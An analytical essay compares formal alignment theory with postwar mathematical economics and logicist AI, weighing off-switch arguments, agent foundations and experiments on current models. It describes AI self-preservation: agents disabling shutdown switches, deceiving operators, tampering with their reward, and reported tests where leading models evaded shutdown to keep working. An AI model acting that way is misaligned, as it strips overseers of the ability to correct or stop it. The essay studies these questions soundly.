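# Where the comparison of alignment theory with mathematical economics and logic-based AI breaks down

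## The two precedents and what a difference between them and alignment has to show

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. Critics of its more formal branches compare it with two earlier attempts to treat a difficult subject mathematically. One is the turn to mathematics in economics after the Second World War. The other is logicist AI, which tried to build intelligent machines by writing knowledge in formal logic and deriving actions from it. Both attracted very able people and produced a lot of correct mathematics, but the critics think people learned little from either about real economies or intelligent behaviour. Defenders answer that alignment theory differs from these precedents in ways that matter. Whether they are right depends on what went wrong in the earlier cases.

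### A question from alignment theory

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Suppose the agent is a machine with an off switch, designed to maximize a score that is 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not. Its operators will press the switch with probability p. The machine's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so disabling the switch scores higher for any p above zero.

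The designers might try to repair this by giving the machine a score of s whenever the operators shut it down. If s is below 1, the machine still scores higher by disabling the switch, and if s is above 1, it scores higher by pressing the switch itself. If s is exactly 1, it is indifferent, so even a tiny loss of score from maintaining the switch would make it prefer to let the switch fail. It is hard to turn "let us switch you off" into a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do.

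In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that almost any goal would by default give a highly capable agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction, because more resources would help it achieve that goal. They asked for a formal understanding of exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why one should expect the practical system to solve it. They wrote that explaining why a practical system works has to wait until one exists, but that researchers could start on the problem statement at once.

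The off-switch calculation assumes that the machine maximizes an expected score. If the AI systems that people build do not choose that way, the arithmetic may be correct and still not describe them. This is the danger of premature formalization, which means stating a problem in mathematics before anyone understands it well enough to know which mathematics fits.

### General equilibrium, Friedman and Leontief

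General equilibrium theory treats all the markets of an economy together. Each household buys the bundle of goods it likes best among those it can afford, each firm picks its most profitable plan, and an equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand in every market at once. *From Modelmania to Datanomics* (Oliveira, 2018) cites the historians Ingrao and Israel, who say the core of the theory consists of existence (whether such prices exist), uniqueness (whether there is only one set of them) and stability (whether the economy returns to them after a disturbance). Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved existence in 1954, for households with perfectly consistent preferences and firms that gain no advantage from size. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the usual assumptions about individuals put almost no limit on how total demand responds to prices,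 so those assumptions guarantee neither uniqueness nor stability.

No real household is that consistent. Milton Friedman had already given a general reply to this kind of complaint in his 1953 essay on method. He wrote that important hypotheses will turn out to have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality". IME's *Essays in Positive Economics*, a digest of the book that contains the essay, explains that such hypotheses keep only the few elements needed for valid predictions. It adds that lack of realism does not by itself make a theory significant. Friedman's defense of false assumptions therefore applies only to theories that predict well, and a proof that some set of equilibrium prices exists yields very few predictions.

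Mathematical tools spread even into the practical branches of economics. A survey of US agricultural economics journals in *Resources*' *Retooling the Mainstream* found 15 articles written purely in English in 1950 and 2 in 1983, while articles using programming and simulation models went from none to 18. New tools don't show that a field has become detached from facts, but Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, accused economics of this in a 1982 letter to *Science*. *Academic Economics* (2022), a post on an economic sociology site, reprints much of the letter. Leontief wrote that economists fill their journals with formulas that lead from "entirely arbitrary assumptions" to "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions". He counted articles in the *American Economic Review* and found that roughly half of those from 1972 to 1981 presented mathematical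 models without any data.

Leontief had a stake in this complaint. Carret (2022), in *Understanding the bitterness of Wassily Leontief*, traces it to the late 1940s, when academic economists rejected his own method, input-output analysis, while governments and industries took it up. The method starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. If X lists the total output of each industry, a is the table of inputs needed per unit of output, and d is what final buyers want, then X = aX + d, and so X = (I − a)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. For example, if a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal and a ton of coal takes a fifth of a ton of steel, then to deliver 90 tons of steel to final buyers, the economy has to make 100 tons. Making that steel takes 50 tons of coal, and producing the coal uses the other 10 tons of steel.

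This model is unrealistic too. It fixes the proportions of inputs, so no firm can replace one input with another, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz objected that it left out how people decide. But the numbers in its table, which Leontief took from engineers and engineering publications, filled what he called the "empty boxes" of general equilibrium theory. Leontief used a simplified mathematical model himself, so his complaint was not about mathematics or even simplification. He disagreed with Friedman about a good deal, but both wanted facts from outside the theory to decide whether it was any good.

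Economics later moved in that direction. Oliveira reports that Daniel Hamermesh classified more than 700 papers in three leading journals and found that the share of theoretical papers fell from 50.7% in 1963 to 19.1% in 2011. *Theory and Measurement* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2016) describes a "partial abandonment of economic theory" in applied microeconomics from the late 1990s. This shift weakens any claim that formal economics was a dead end. It also shows that the correction took decades, even though economists could observe real economies throughout.

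### Logicist AI

John McCarthy set out the founding proposal of logicist AI in a 1959 paper, *Programs with Common Sense*. He imagined a program called the advice taker that would store all its knowledge as sentences in logic. Some sentences would state particular facts, such as "I am at my desk," "the desk is at home," and "the car is at home." Others would state general rules, for instance that a person can walk between two places in the same house or drive between two places in the same county. Given the goal of being at the airport, the program would deduce that it should walk to the car and then drive.

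McCarthy hoped for a machine that people could improve by telling it things, without rewriting its code. Because the rules were general, a fact learned for one purpose could be used for any other. In 1979 Patrick Hayes widened the ambition by proposing to write down in logic much of what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how liquids behave in containers. He recommended writing the axioms before any programs.

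An early problem appeared in 1969, when McCarthy and Hayes were trying to prove formally that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Without such assumptions, they could not deduce that things stay as they are when nobody touches them, and an everyday scene contains a vast number of such things. Researchers found ways to handle this problem in restricted settings, but nobody built a general commonsense reasoner, and Drew McDermott, a prominent member of the programme, publicly gave up on the programme in 1987. The most capable AI systems today learn from data instead of running on hand-written axioms.

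### The argument from precedent

Put in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Mathematical economists and logicist AI researchers fixed their subjects in mathematics before anyone understood those subjects well enough to know which mathematics fitted.
2. They obtained rigorous results, but the results did not explain real economies or produce generally intelligent machines.
3. The failures came from the way these researchers worked, and not from bad luck or lack of talent.
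4. Alignment theorists work in the same way: they choose a formal picture of an agent and prove things about it.
5. Unless something about alignment removes what caused the earlier failures, one should expect rigorous results that do little to make real AI systems safe.

The second step is open to dispute, since economists did learn from their models and later corrected course. The bigger weakness is that the critics rely on only two cases, which they chose because they ended badly. Soares and Fallenstein offer computer chess as a case that ended well. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations, working back from the final positions. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea gave programmers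 the concepts they needed to write practical chess programs. This is a success for unbounded analysis, which means solving a problem assuming unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on real machines.

Chess is a favorable example, though, because people wrote its rules, so a tree of moves was clearly the right mathematics, and anyone could test a chess program by playing against it. Alignment theorists have neither advantage to the same degree. Determining whether their work resembles Shannon's or Debreu's requires asking why the failures happened, not just counting successes and failures.

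### Three causes of failure

One cause is that the theories made false assumptions about the things they described. Real households do not have the preferences that the equilibrium theorems require, and much of what people know about telephones and liquids may not consist of sentences. A false assumption alone is a weak objection to a model, as Friedman's essay makes plain, because every useful model leaves things out. The objection is stronger when the conclusion depends on the false assumption. Alignment theory has a clear candidate for such an assumption in the work of Marcus Hutter, who described an ideal agent that exchanges signals with an environment separate from itself. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on. To their credit, Soares and Fallenstein point this out and list fixing it as an open problem, but knowing that an assumption is false does not show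 how to replace it.

Theories can also go wrong when nobody checks them against observations or experiments. Economists had data, but if Leontief was right, many didn't use it. Logicists could have run programs, but a researcher who followed Hayes's advice might spend years writing axioms first. Without a check, a false assumption can survive as long as the mathematics built on it remains interesting. A theorist writing in 2014 about agents smarter than any human had no such agent to examine.

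The remaining cause is career incentives. If researchers earn posts and reputations for elegant and tractable work, they will pick assumptions that make proofs possible, whether or not the assumptions are true. Leontief blamed the tenured members of leading departments, who controlled the training and promotion of younger economists, and compared their methods with those of the Marines at the Parris Island training camp. Oliveira blames the top journals, and cites George Stigler's estimate that in the 1960s one article in such a journal added $10,000 to $20,000 to an economist's lifetime earnings. Biddle and Hamermesh found that theorists still earned a wage premium after applied economists had partly turned away from theory. This is consistent with the charge but doesn't prove it, since employers may simply be paying for scarce ability. In alignment, Soares and Fallenstein say they chose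 problems partly because they were tractable. Researchers have to start somewhere, but a field that always starts where proofs are easy can drift far from its subject.

These causes feed one another. Career rewards favour convenient assumptions, and without an outside check nobody finds out which of them matter.

### What a difference has to do

Most differences between one field and another are irrelevant to this comparison. A difference between alignment and a precedent matters only if it removes a cause of the earlier failure. Even then, the remaining causes may be enough to make the theory fail, so one also has to check them.

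Much of the defence depends on a distinction between two uses of a model. A descriptive model is meant to explain or predict something that already exists, and people judge it by how well it does so. A design model helps people decide how to build something, and they judge it by how the built thing performs. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) opens with a version of this distinction taken from John Neville Keynes, who separated the science of what is from an art, "a system of rules for the attainment of a given end". The same mathematics can serve both purposes. Leontief's table described the American economy, and governments then used tables like it to plan. Economists who work in market design write the rules of auctions, matching systems and other markets.

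The first difference defenders propose is that alignment theory concerns systems still to be built and may shape them. An engineer may be able to build a machine that meets a theorem's assumptions, whereas an economist cannot change households to fit a theorem. That could remove the problem of false assumptions, provided that builders have this much control over what they make and use the theory. The theory would still lack a check in the meantime, because nobody can test a model against a system that does not exist.

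Defenders also point out that alignment theory aims at safety, not capability. The logicists needed a machine that could cope with all of everyday life, but a safety theorist can sometimes do useful work by finding one way a design goes wrong, as the off-switch calculation does with a machine far simpler than any real one. False assumptions may then do less harm, and researchers may earn credit for finding dangers as well as for elegant proofs. However, the aim of safety could also make the outside check weaker than it was for the logicists. Everybody can see when a supposedly clever machine is not clever, but an unsafe machine may behave well until the occasion that matters, particularly if it has reasons to deceive its operators.

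The last proposed difference is that alignment theorists can seek a worst-case guarantee, a proved lower bound on the outcome for every agent in a stated class. The class is the set of possible agents the theorem covers, and a distribution also assigns each agent a probability. Suppose the class has three agents, and a safeguard leads to outcomes worth 10, 10 and 2 depending on which of them the AI system turns out to be. If their probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, the average outcome is 9.2, but this figure depends on those probabilities being right, while the worst-case figure is 2 whatever they are. Economists have often had to assume what a typical buyer or firm is like, and a theorist who proves a worst-case bound can drop that assumption. The theorist still has to choose the class. If the real system is outside it, neither figure applies, and a class wide enough to be sure of including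 the system may be too wide for anyone to prove a useful bound.

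## Formalizing systems that do not exist yet

An economist who doubts a model can compare it with a market. Suppose a rise in the price of flour adds 10 cents to the cost of making a loaf of bread. If the bakeries in a town compete so hard that bread sells for what it costs to make, its price should rise by the full 10 cents. If the town has only one bakery, and every extra cent on the price drives away the same number of customers, the bakery earns most by raising the price 5 cents. Anyone can look up the price of bread and see which model fits better. Changes in rents or wages in the same month may make the comparison misleading, but the economist can repeat it with other towns and other years.

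An alignment theorist cannot test a prediction on an AI system that does not exist yet. The off-switch calculation implies that a machine maximizing its chance of finishing a task will disable its switch. To check whether a machine far more capable than people behaves like that, a theorist would need such a machine and a way of knowing what it maximizes. The theorist would also need a reliable way to stop it if the experiment went badly, which is what the theory is supposed to provide.

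### Research without direct access

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. Each also fails in some field other than alignment.

- Boundedness: the difficulty has a known limit, such as the heaviest load a bridge must carry. Theorists of distributed computing often have no such limit, because a message between machines may take any length of time.
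- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself. Geologists and archaeologists often cannot, because they study past events.
- Iteration: people can fail safely and try again. Those who work to prevent nuclear war cannot.
- Relaxed ergodicity: the range of things a system might do now is a good guide to what it will do later. In finance, one crash can matter more than everything before it.
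- Closedness: researchers can study the thing apart from its surroundings. In computer security, attackers have got around this by reading secrets from a processor's power consumption.
- Newtonian response: an intervention has a straightforward effect. Cancer cells can adapt when a drug blocks only some of their signaling pathways.

Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because all six fail at once. The failures also make each other worse. If direct access were the only thing missing, researchers could wait for powerful AI systems to exist and then study them. That plan depends on being able to fail and try again. Apollo engineers had engines blow up and seams evaporate, and they reached the Moon by testing and fixing parts until the parts stopped breaking. An AI system that could change the world faster than anyone could interrupt it might leave no chance for a second attempt. Shimi concludes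 that researchers must either solve the problem before running such a system or find guarantees that they can safely learn from failures.

Much depends on how suddenly AI systems become that powerful. If they improve in small steps, and people survive the failures at each step, researchers regain some direct access and some ability to iterate. Shimi allows for this and asks only that people argue for such an assumption openly. Economists also study systems that react awkwardly to interventions, and Shimi gives markets as an example. But economists can observe markets directly and try a policy again elsewhere, and they still took decades to correct course. Alignment theorists face similar temptations and have fewer ways to correct them.

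### Known laws and unknown phenomena

Some theorists think they can make progress without new observations. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that asks what agents are in general, whatever they are made of. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that this work is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, whereas Altair wants to understand something real. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks people already know the laws that apply to AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. For example, a theorist might ask what fraction of AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or staying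 switched on.

On this view, what people already know determines the answer, just as a set of axioms determines whether a conjecture is true. Chemistry was different because everyday experience is consistent with many theories of matter. Altair believes that decades of living among agents and intensive discussion with other researchers provide enough information. To Altair, being asked about planned experiments sounds like being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype".

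Knowing the laws removes one source of error, since nobody has to wonder whether a computer obeys its program, but people can know the laws and still be unable to derive what they want from them. Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air, and they still need measurements and simulations to forecast next week's weather. The difficulty is greater with modern AI, because engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure finds the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves. Engineers can know how the procedure works without knowing which numbers it will find. In a reply to Altair's post, Mateusz Bagiński thought a theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe the rest. Bagiński considered this an open question, and Altair's argument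 does not settle it.

### The precedent of computability theory

The theory of computation is Altair's main precedent, because mathematicians worked out its core before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains the other machine's table. He also proved that no such machine can solve certain problems.

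The best-known limit, in its modern form, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H's output is that it doesn't, and runs forever if H's output is that it does. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof did not require building a computer, and the result has held for every computer built since.

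Altair thinks that people in the time of Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, could have developed the theory of computation without knowing about transistors. Archimedes probably could not have, since nothing in his experience pointed to the idea. Altair adds that researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. These are counterexamples to the claim that a mathematical theory of unbuilt machines will inevitably fail to match reality.

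It is less clear how far alignment resembles them. Altair wrote that Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers, but two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this. Citing Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing from memory, dsj wrote that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had posed the problem by asking for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. Altair admitted to not being very confident about the history. If dsj is right, computability theory shows that a theory can turn out to fit later machines, but it is weaker evidence on whether people can deliberately produce the theory that a future technology will need.

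Turing could also study an existing process, and he justified his definition by analyzing what a person does when calculating on paper. Alonzo Church had meanwhile arrived at a very different-looking definition that picked out exactly the same functions, which gave mathematicians good reason to think they had found the right concept. Agent theorists have nothing comparable yet. Altair wrote that they are still working out which mathematical objects to use and, after more than three years of work, did not have a theory that made strong claims. Turing's theory also fits computers because engineers design them to follow explicit rules, whereas they do not train neural networks to satisfy a definition of an agent.

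### What an unbounded solution provides

Alignment theorists often use unbounded analysis, and their favorite illustration is chess. In an 1836 essay, Poe argued that no machine could play chess. The essay was about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it. He contrasted chess with the calculations of Babbage's machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before.

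Shannon's 1950 paper contains the idea that Poe was missing. Shannon gives every finished game a value: 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. He then works backwards. A position where White is to move gets the highest value among the positions White can reach, and a position where Black is to move gets the lowest value among those Black can reach. If the game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, the tree of possible games is finite, so this procedure eventually gives every position a value. A perfect player moves to the position with the best value for their side. Each step of the calculation follows necessarily from the one before, as in Babbage's machine, but the result is a choice of move.

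No computer can carry this out, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of typical length, by Shannon's estimate. He therefore suggested looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are, for instance by counting pieces. Later programmers found ways of skipping parts of the tree. Suppose White already has a move that guarantees a draw, worth 0. While examining a second move, the program finds a reply that wins for Black, worth −1. It can ignore Black's other replies, because the second move is now certain to be worse than the first. This method is called alpha-beta pruning. IBM's Deep Blue used it, along with a great deal of chess knowledge and special hardware, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

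An unbounded solution shows that a task makes sense and that a machine can do it in principle. It also gives programmers something to approximate. Poe could not have invented alpha-beta pruning, because it speeds up a search through the game tree and he did not have the idea of that search. But the solution does not show how to get an answer in the time available or which approximations preserve what matters, and in chess those questions took another 47 years to answer. This gap may matter more for safety, because a poor approximation of a safe design may not be safe at all, whereas a poor approximation of perfect chess only loses some games.

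Alignment theorists also use the method to find out what they do not understand. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) imagines a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximize a score that came out of an indestructible box, researchers would know how to write the program. The program would treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradicted its observations, and favor the shorter ones among the rest. It would then take the actions that these hypotheses predicted would score highest, without ever needing to know how the box worked. If the box were breakable, though, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.

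A machine meant to produce diamond would not be given a score for it, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count the ones with the right bonds. It would have to keep doing this after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this even with unlimited computing power, and took that as a sign that a basic idea was missing.

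One commenter replied that assuming unlimited computing power could direct attention to the wrong problem. A machine with unlimited resources can look for a single true model of the world, so it has to identify carbon again when that model changes. A machine with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only where the extra precision justified the extra computation. It would still have to connect the word "carbon" in one model to the right particles in another, but the commenter thought this was a different problem that AI researchers would probably have to solve anyway to build a capable system.

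Soares expected that a programmer from the future would be able to explain how an AI system comes to model the world at several levels. He wondered whether Jacob Cannell, another critic in the comments, expected the programmer to answer that it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers in late 2026 would have to say something much closer to the neural-net answer. So engineers did not need an unbounded solution to build capable systems, though the chess story might suggest that they would. But they still lack the understanding Soares was asking for, and the original worry in the post was about people building powerful systems without it.

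### People, current models and forgotten theories

The most detailed reply to Altair came from an anonymous commenter who works outside AI safety. The commenter pointed out that theorists can already study people, who are generally intelligent and sometimes act as agents, and today's AI models, which are easy to experiment on. The commenter asked why a theory of agency that applies to neither should be expected to apply to the first very powerful AI system, and quoted a prediction by Soares that the first minds people make will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess". If so, those minds may resemble people and current models more than they resemble the tidy agents the theory describes.

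The commenter also objected to the use of success stories, because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Computation may also be a special case, an intuitive idea that happened to have a simple and precise definition. Attempts to define plenty of other intuitive ideas have all failed, and nobody yet knows which group agency belongs to.

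Another commenter, aysja, answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought experiments, citing Galileo's ideas about motion and Einstein's about simultaneity. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that counting failures leaves out the value of the few successes. The anonymous critic replied that physicists accepted these ideas only after experiments had corrected and confirmed them.

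Einstein used a thought experiment to show that two observers can disagree about whether events are simultaneous. Lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and a person standing on the platform midway between the strikes sees the two flashes at the same moment. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving toward the front flash and away from the rear one, so he sees the front flash first. If light travels at the same speed for both of them, the passenger has to conclude that the front strike happened first. Einstein needed no new experiment to see this, but his premise about the speed of light came from a theory of electromagnetism that decades of experiments supported. Agent theorists can reason in the same way, but most of their premises lack that kind of support, including the assumption that a capable AI system will maximize an expected score.

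Altair conceded a good deal in these exchanges. Altair wrote that doubting the value of experiments for the present work did not mean avoiding all contact with reality, and that the aim was a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". This fits poorly with the original post, which argued that existing models do not display the phenomenon in question. That is itself a claim about existing models, and the way to settle it is to test them.

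### Tests on current models

Soares and Fallenstein had no capable AI agents to examine in 2014. In late 2026 such agents carry out long software projects with little help, so the theory's subject now partly exists. But the theory is mainly about systems much more capable than people, which may pursue their goals more consistently than present models do, or hide them better. Results from present models cannot prove or refute claims about such systems, but they can show whether the theory's concepts apply to anything people know how to build.

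The off-switch calculation has been tested in this way. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to keep answering problems 88% to 95% of the time, roughly as the calculation predicts. But adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3, 0% in GPT-5 and 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. A theory that treats a machine's goal as fixed does not explain why a sentence or two of instruction can change its behavior so much.

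The calculation also assumes that a machine works toward whatever outcome it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that large language models choose between outcomes consistently enough to have a coherent system of values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether those values motivate the models. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking.

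The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other for one it had ranked low. A panel of three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promises. Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the non-tied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

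The models could write better entries and the judges could notice the improvement, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged the models to do well. The models also did not ignore the promises altogether. When the promised outcome was harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promise attached. The study gives good reason not to infer from a model's consistent choices that it will work toward what it chooses. But it only measured how well models wrote, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences did predict what they refused to do and what advice they gave about donations.

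Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models' errors are over longer tasks. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as consistent as smaller models or less so.

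This counts against picturing a failing AI system as one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. But the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. The experiments did not include that case, which is the one alignment theorists fear most.

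A theory can also recommend a design for researchers to test. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One way to avoid this is to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and only try to do well within whatever length they get. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) did this by penalizing agents for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could influence when shutdown happened by giving something up. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59%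 of the prompts before training and on 1% afterwards.

The training therefore carried over to a situation the models had not seen, although both models still had a substantial chance of interfering. Thorstad objects that neutrality makes such agents perform worse. In the simple games that Cullen and colleagues also used, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, but still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with the best possible result for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

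## How a theory can reach the system it is about

Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models to follow a design developed from a theorem. Defenders have this kind of influence in mind when they argue that alignment theory may shape the systems it describes. For that to happen, the theory has to reach the system. Developers can use the theory when they build the system, or the system can learn it from text, since language models learn from what people write about AI.

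### From a theorem to a trained model

Suppose an assistant calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant first shows the plan to a user who knows whether it is good, the user will allow a good plan and switch the assistant off before a bad one. Showing the plan first is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An assistant that maximizes value to its user, but is unsure what the user values, has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

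Before turning this result into a design rule, a theorist has to check how much it depends on the user judging perfectly. If the user judges wrongly a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, which is still better than 2. But if the assistant is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting only 6.5, so the assistant does better by ignoring the user. The rule "make the machine uncertain" is too simple, because the result also depends on how reliable the machine takes people to be.

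Developers then have to adopt the rule. They may never hear of it, or they may find that it makes their product slower or less useful than a competitor's.

The next step is the hardest with current AI. A programmer who writes a decision procedure by hand can put the rule into the code, and others can check that it is there. The developers of a language model choose only the network, the data and a way of scoring outputs, and many different settings of the network's parameters would score equally well. A model might wait for the user in every training example because it has learned to estimate what the user values, or because it has learned that people in such transcripts usually wait. These two models would behave differently in situations that training did not cover, and the developers cannot tell which one they have by reading the code.

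Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a search satisfying a score in a way its designers left out of their model. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

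Even if training produces the right property, the model has to keep it. Developers usually train a model in several stages, customers may train it further, and users put it in situations nobody tested.

### What theorists expected of builders

Soares and Fallenstein argued that where mistakes can kill people, engineers need some of the theory before they build, though they knew that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. Most of their agenda concerns four questions. How should an agent reason about a world that contains the agent? How should it decide when others can predict its decision? How should it assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not had time to work out? And how can it trust a successor more intelligent than itself?

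They hoped, among other things, that theory would help people delegate, and did not expect the answers to go straight into a program. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a capable machine for faster approximations to it. Someone without that understanding would find it much harder to ask for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim, or to recognize them in the answer. The machine itself does not have to fit the theory, so this use avoids some of the difficulties of training, but people must be able to trust the machine's answers.

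The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) published a 2013 conversation about who would use such results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had little hope of handing results to an arbitrary AI project that was close to success. He thought the project would need to have worked with great concern for safety "from the ground up". Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with a very different architecture from one designed for safety.

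Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it to a project. He thought building it in from the start requires less technical work but more persuasion. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a system would be dangerous merely because it contained learned parts that nobody could interpret. Yudkowsky agreed about parts that only recognize images, but he was nervous about choosing whatever policy had worked best in thousands of simulations, particularly if that policy could modify the system. He worried that the real world might differ from the simulations in a way that mattered.

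In 2017 Daniel Dewey assessed the research on the four questions. Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of the institute's funders, and gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Dewey lowered the figure to about 10% after taking other research into account, because training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising and might leave little for the theory to add.

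Dewey could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had called Hutter's ideal agent a useful inspiration, which Dewey considered a much weaker benefit. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Few AI researchers outside the institute supported the work, and Dewey counted this against it. This is weaker evidence, and Dewey noted that professional philosophers had also shown little interest in the institute's decision theory, even though Dewey thought it was very good. An attempt to apply such axioms to existing systems was most likely to change Dewey's mind.

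Muehlhauser's guess about the fastest route has held up well. Developers built the leading models of 2026 with very large-scale machine learning, and they now use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well in practice tasks. This is close to the process that made Yudkowsky nervous. Developers also trained the models heavily on human examples and judgments, as Dewey expected, but whether this will be enough for more powerful systems remains uncertain. Dewey's 20% estimate has not had a proper test, because it was about a mature theory, and Altair still did not have one in 2025.

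### A formula that developers did adopt

Mathematics about choice has nevertheless entered the construction of language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

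P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, A should win 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let r be an answer's score, p₀ its probability under the original model, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × e^(r/β). For example, if β is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely but differ in score by 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

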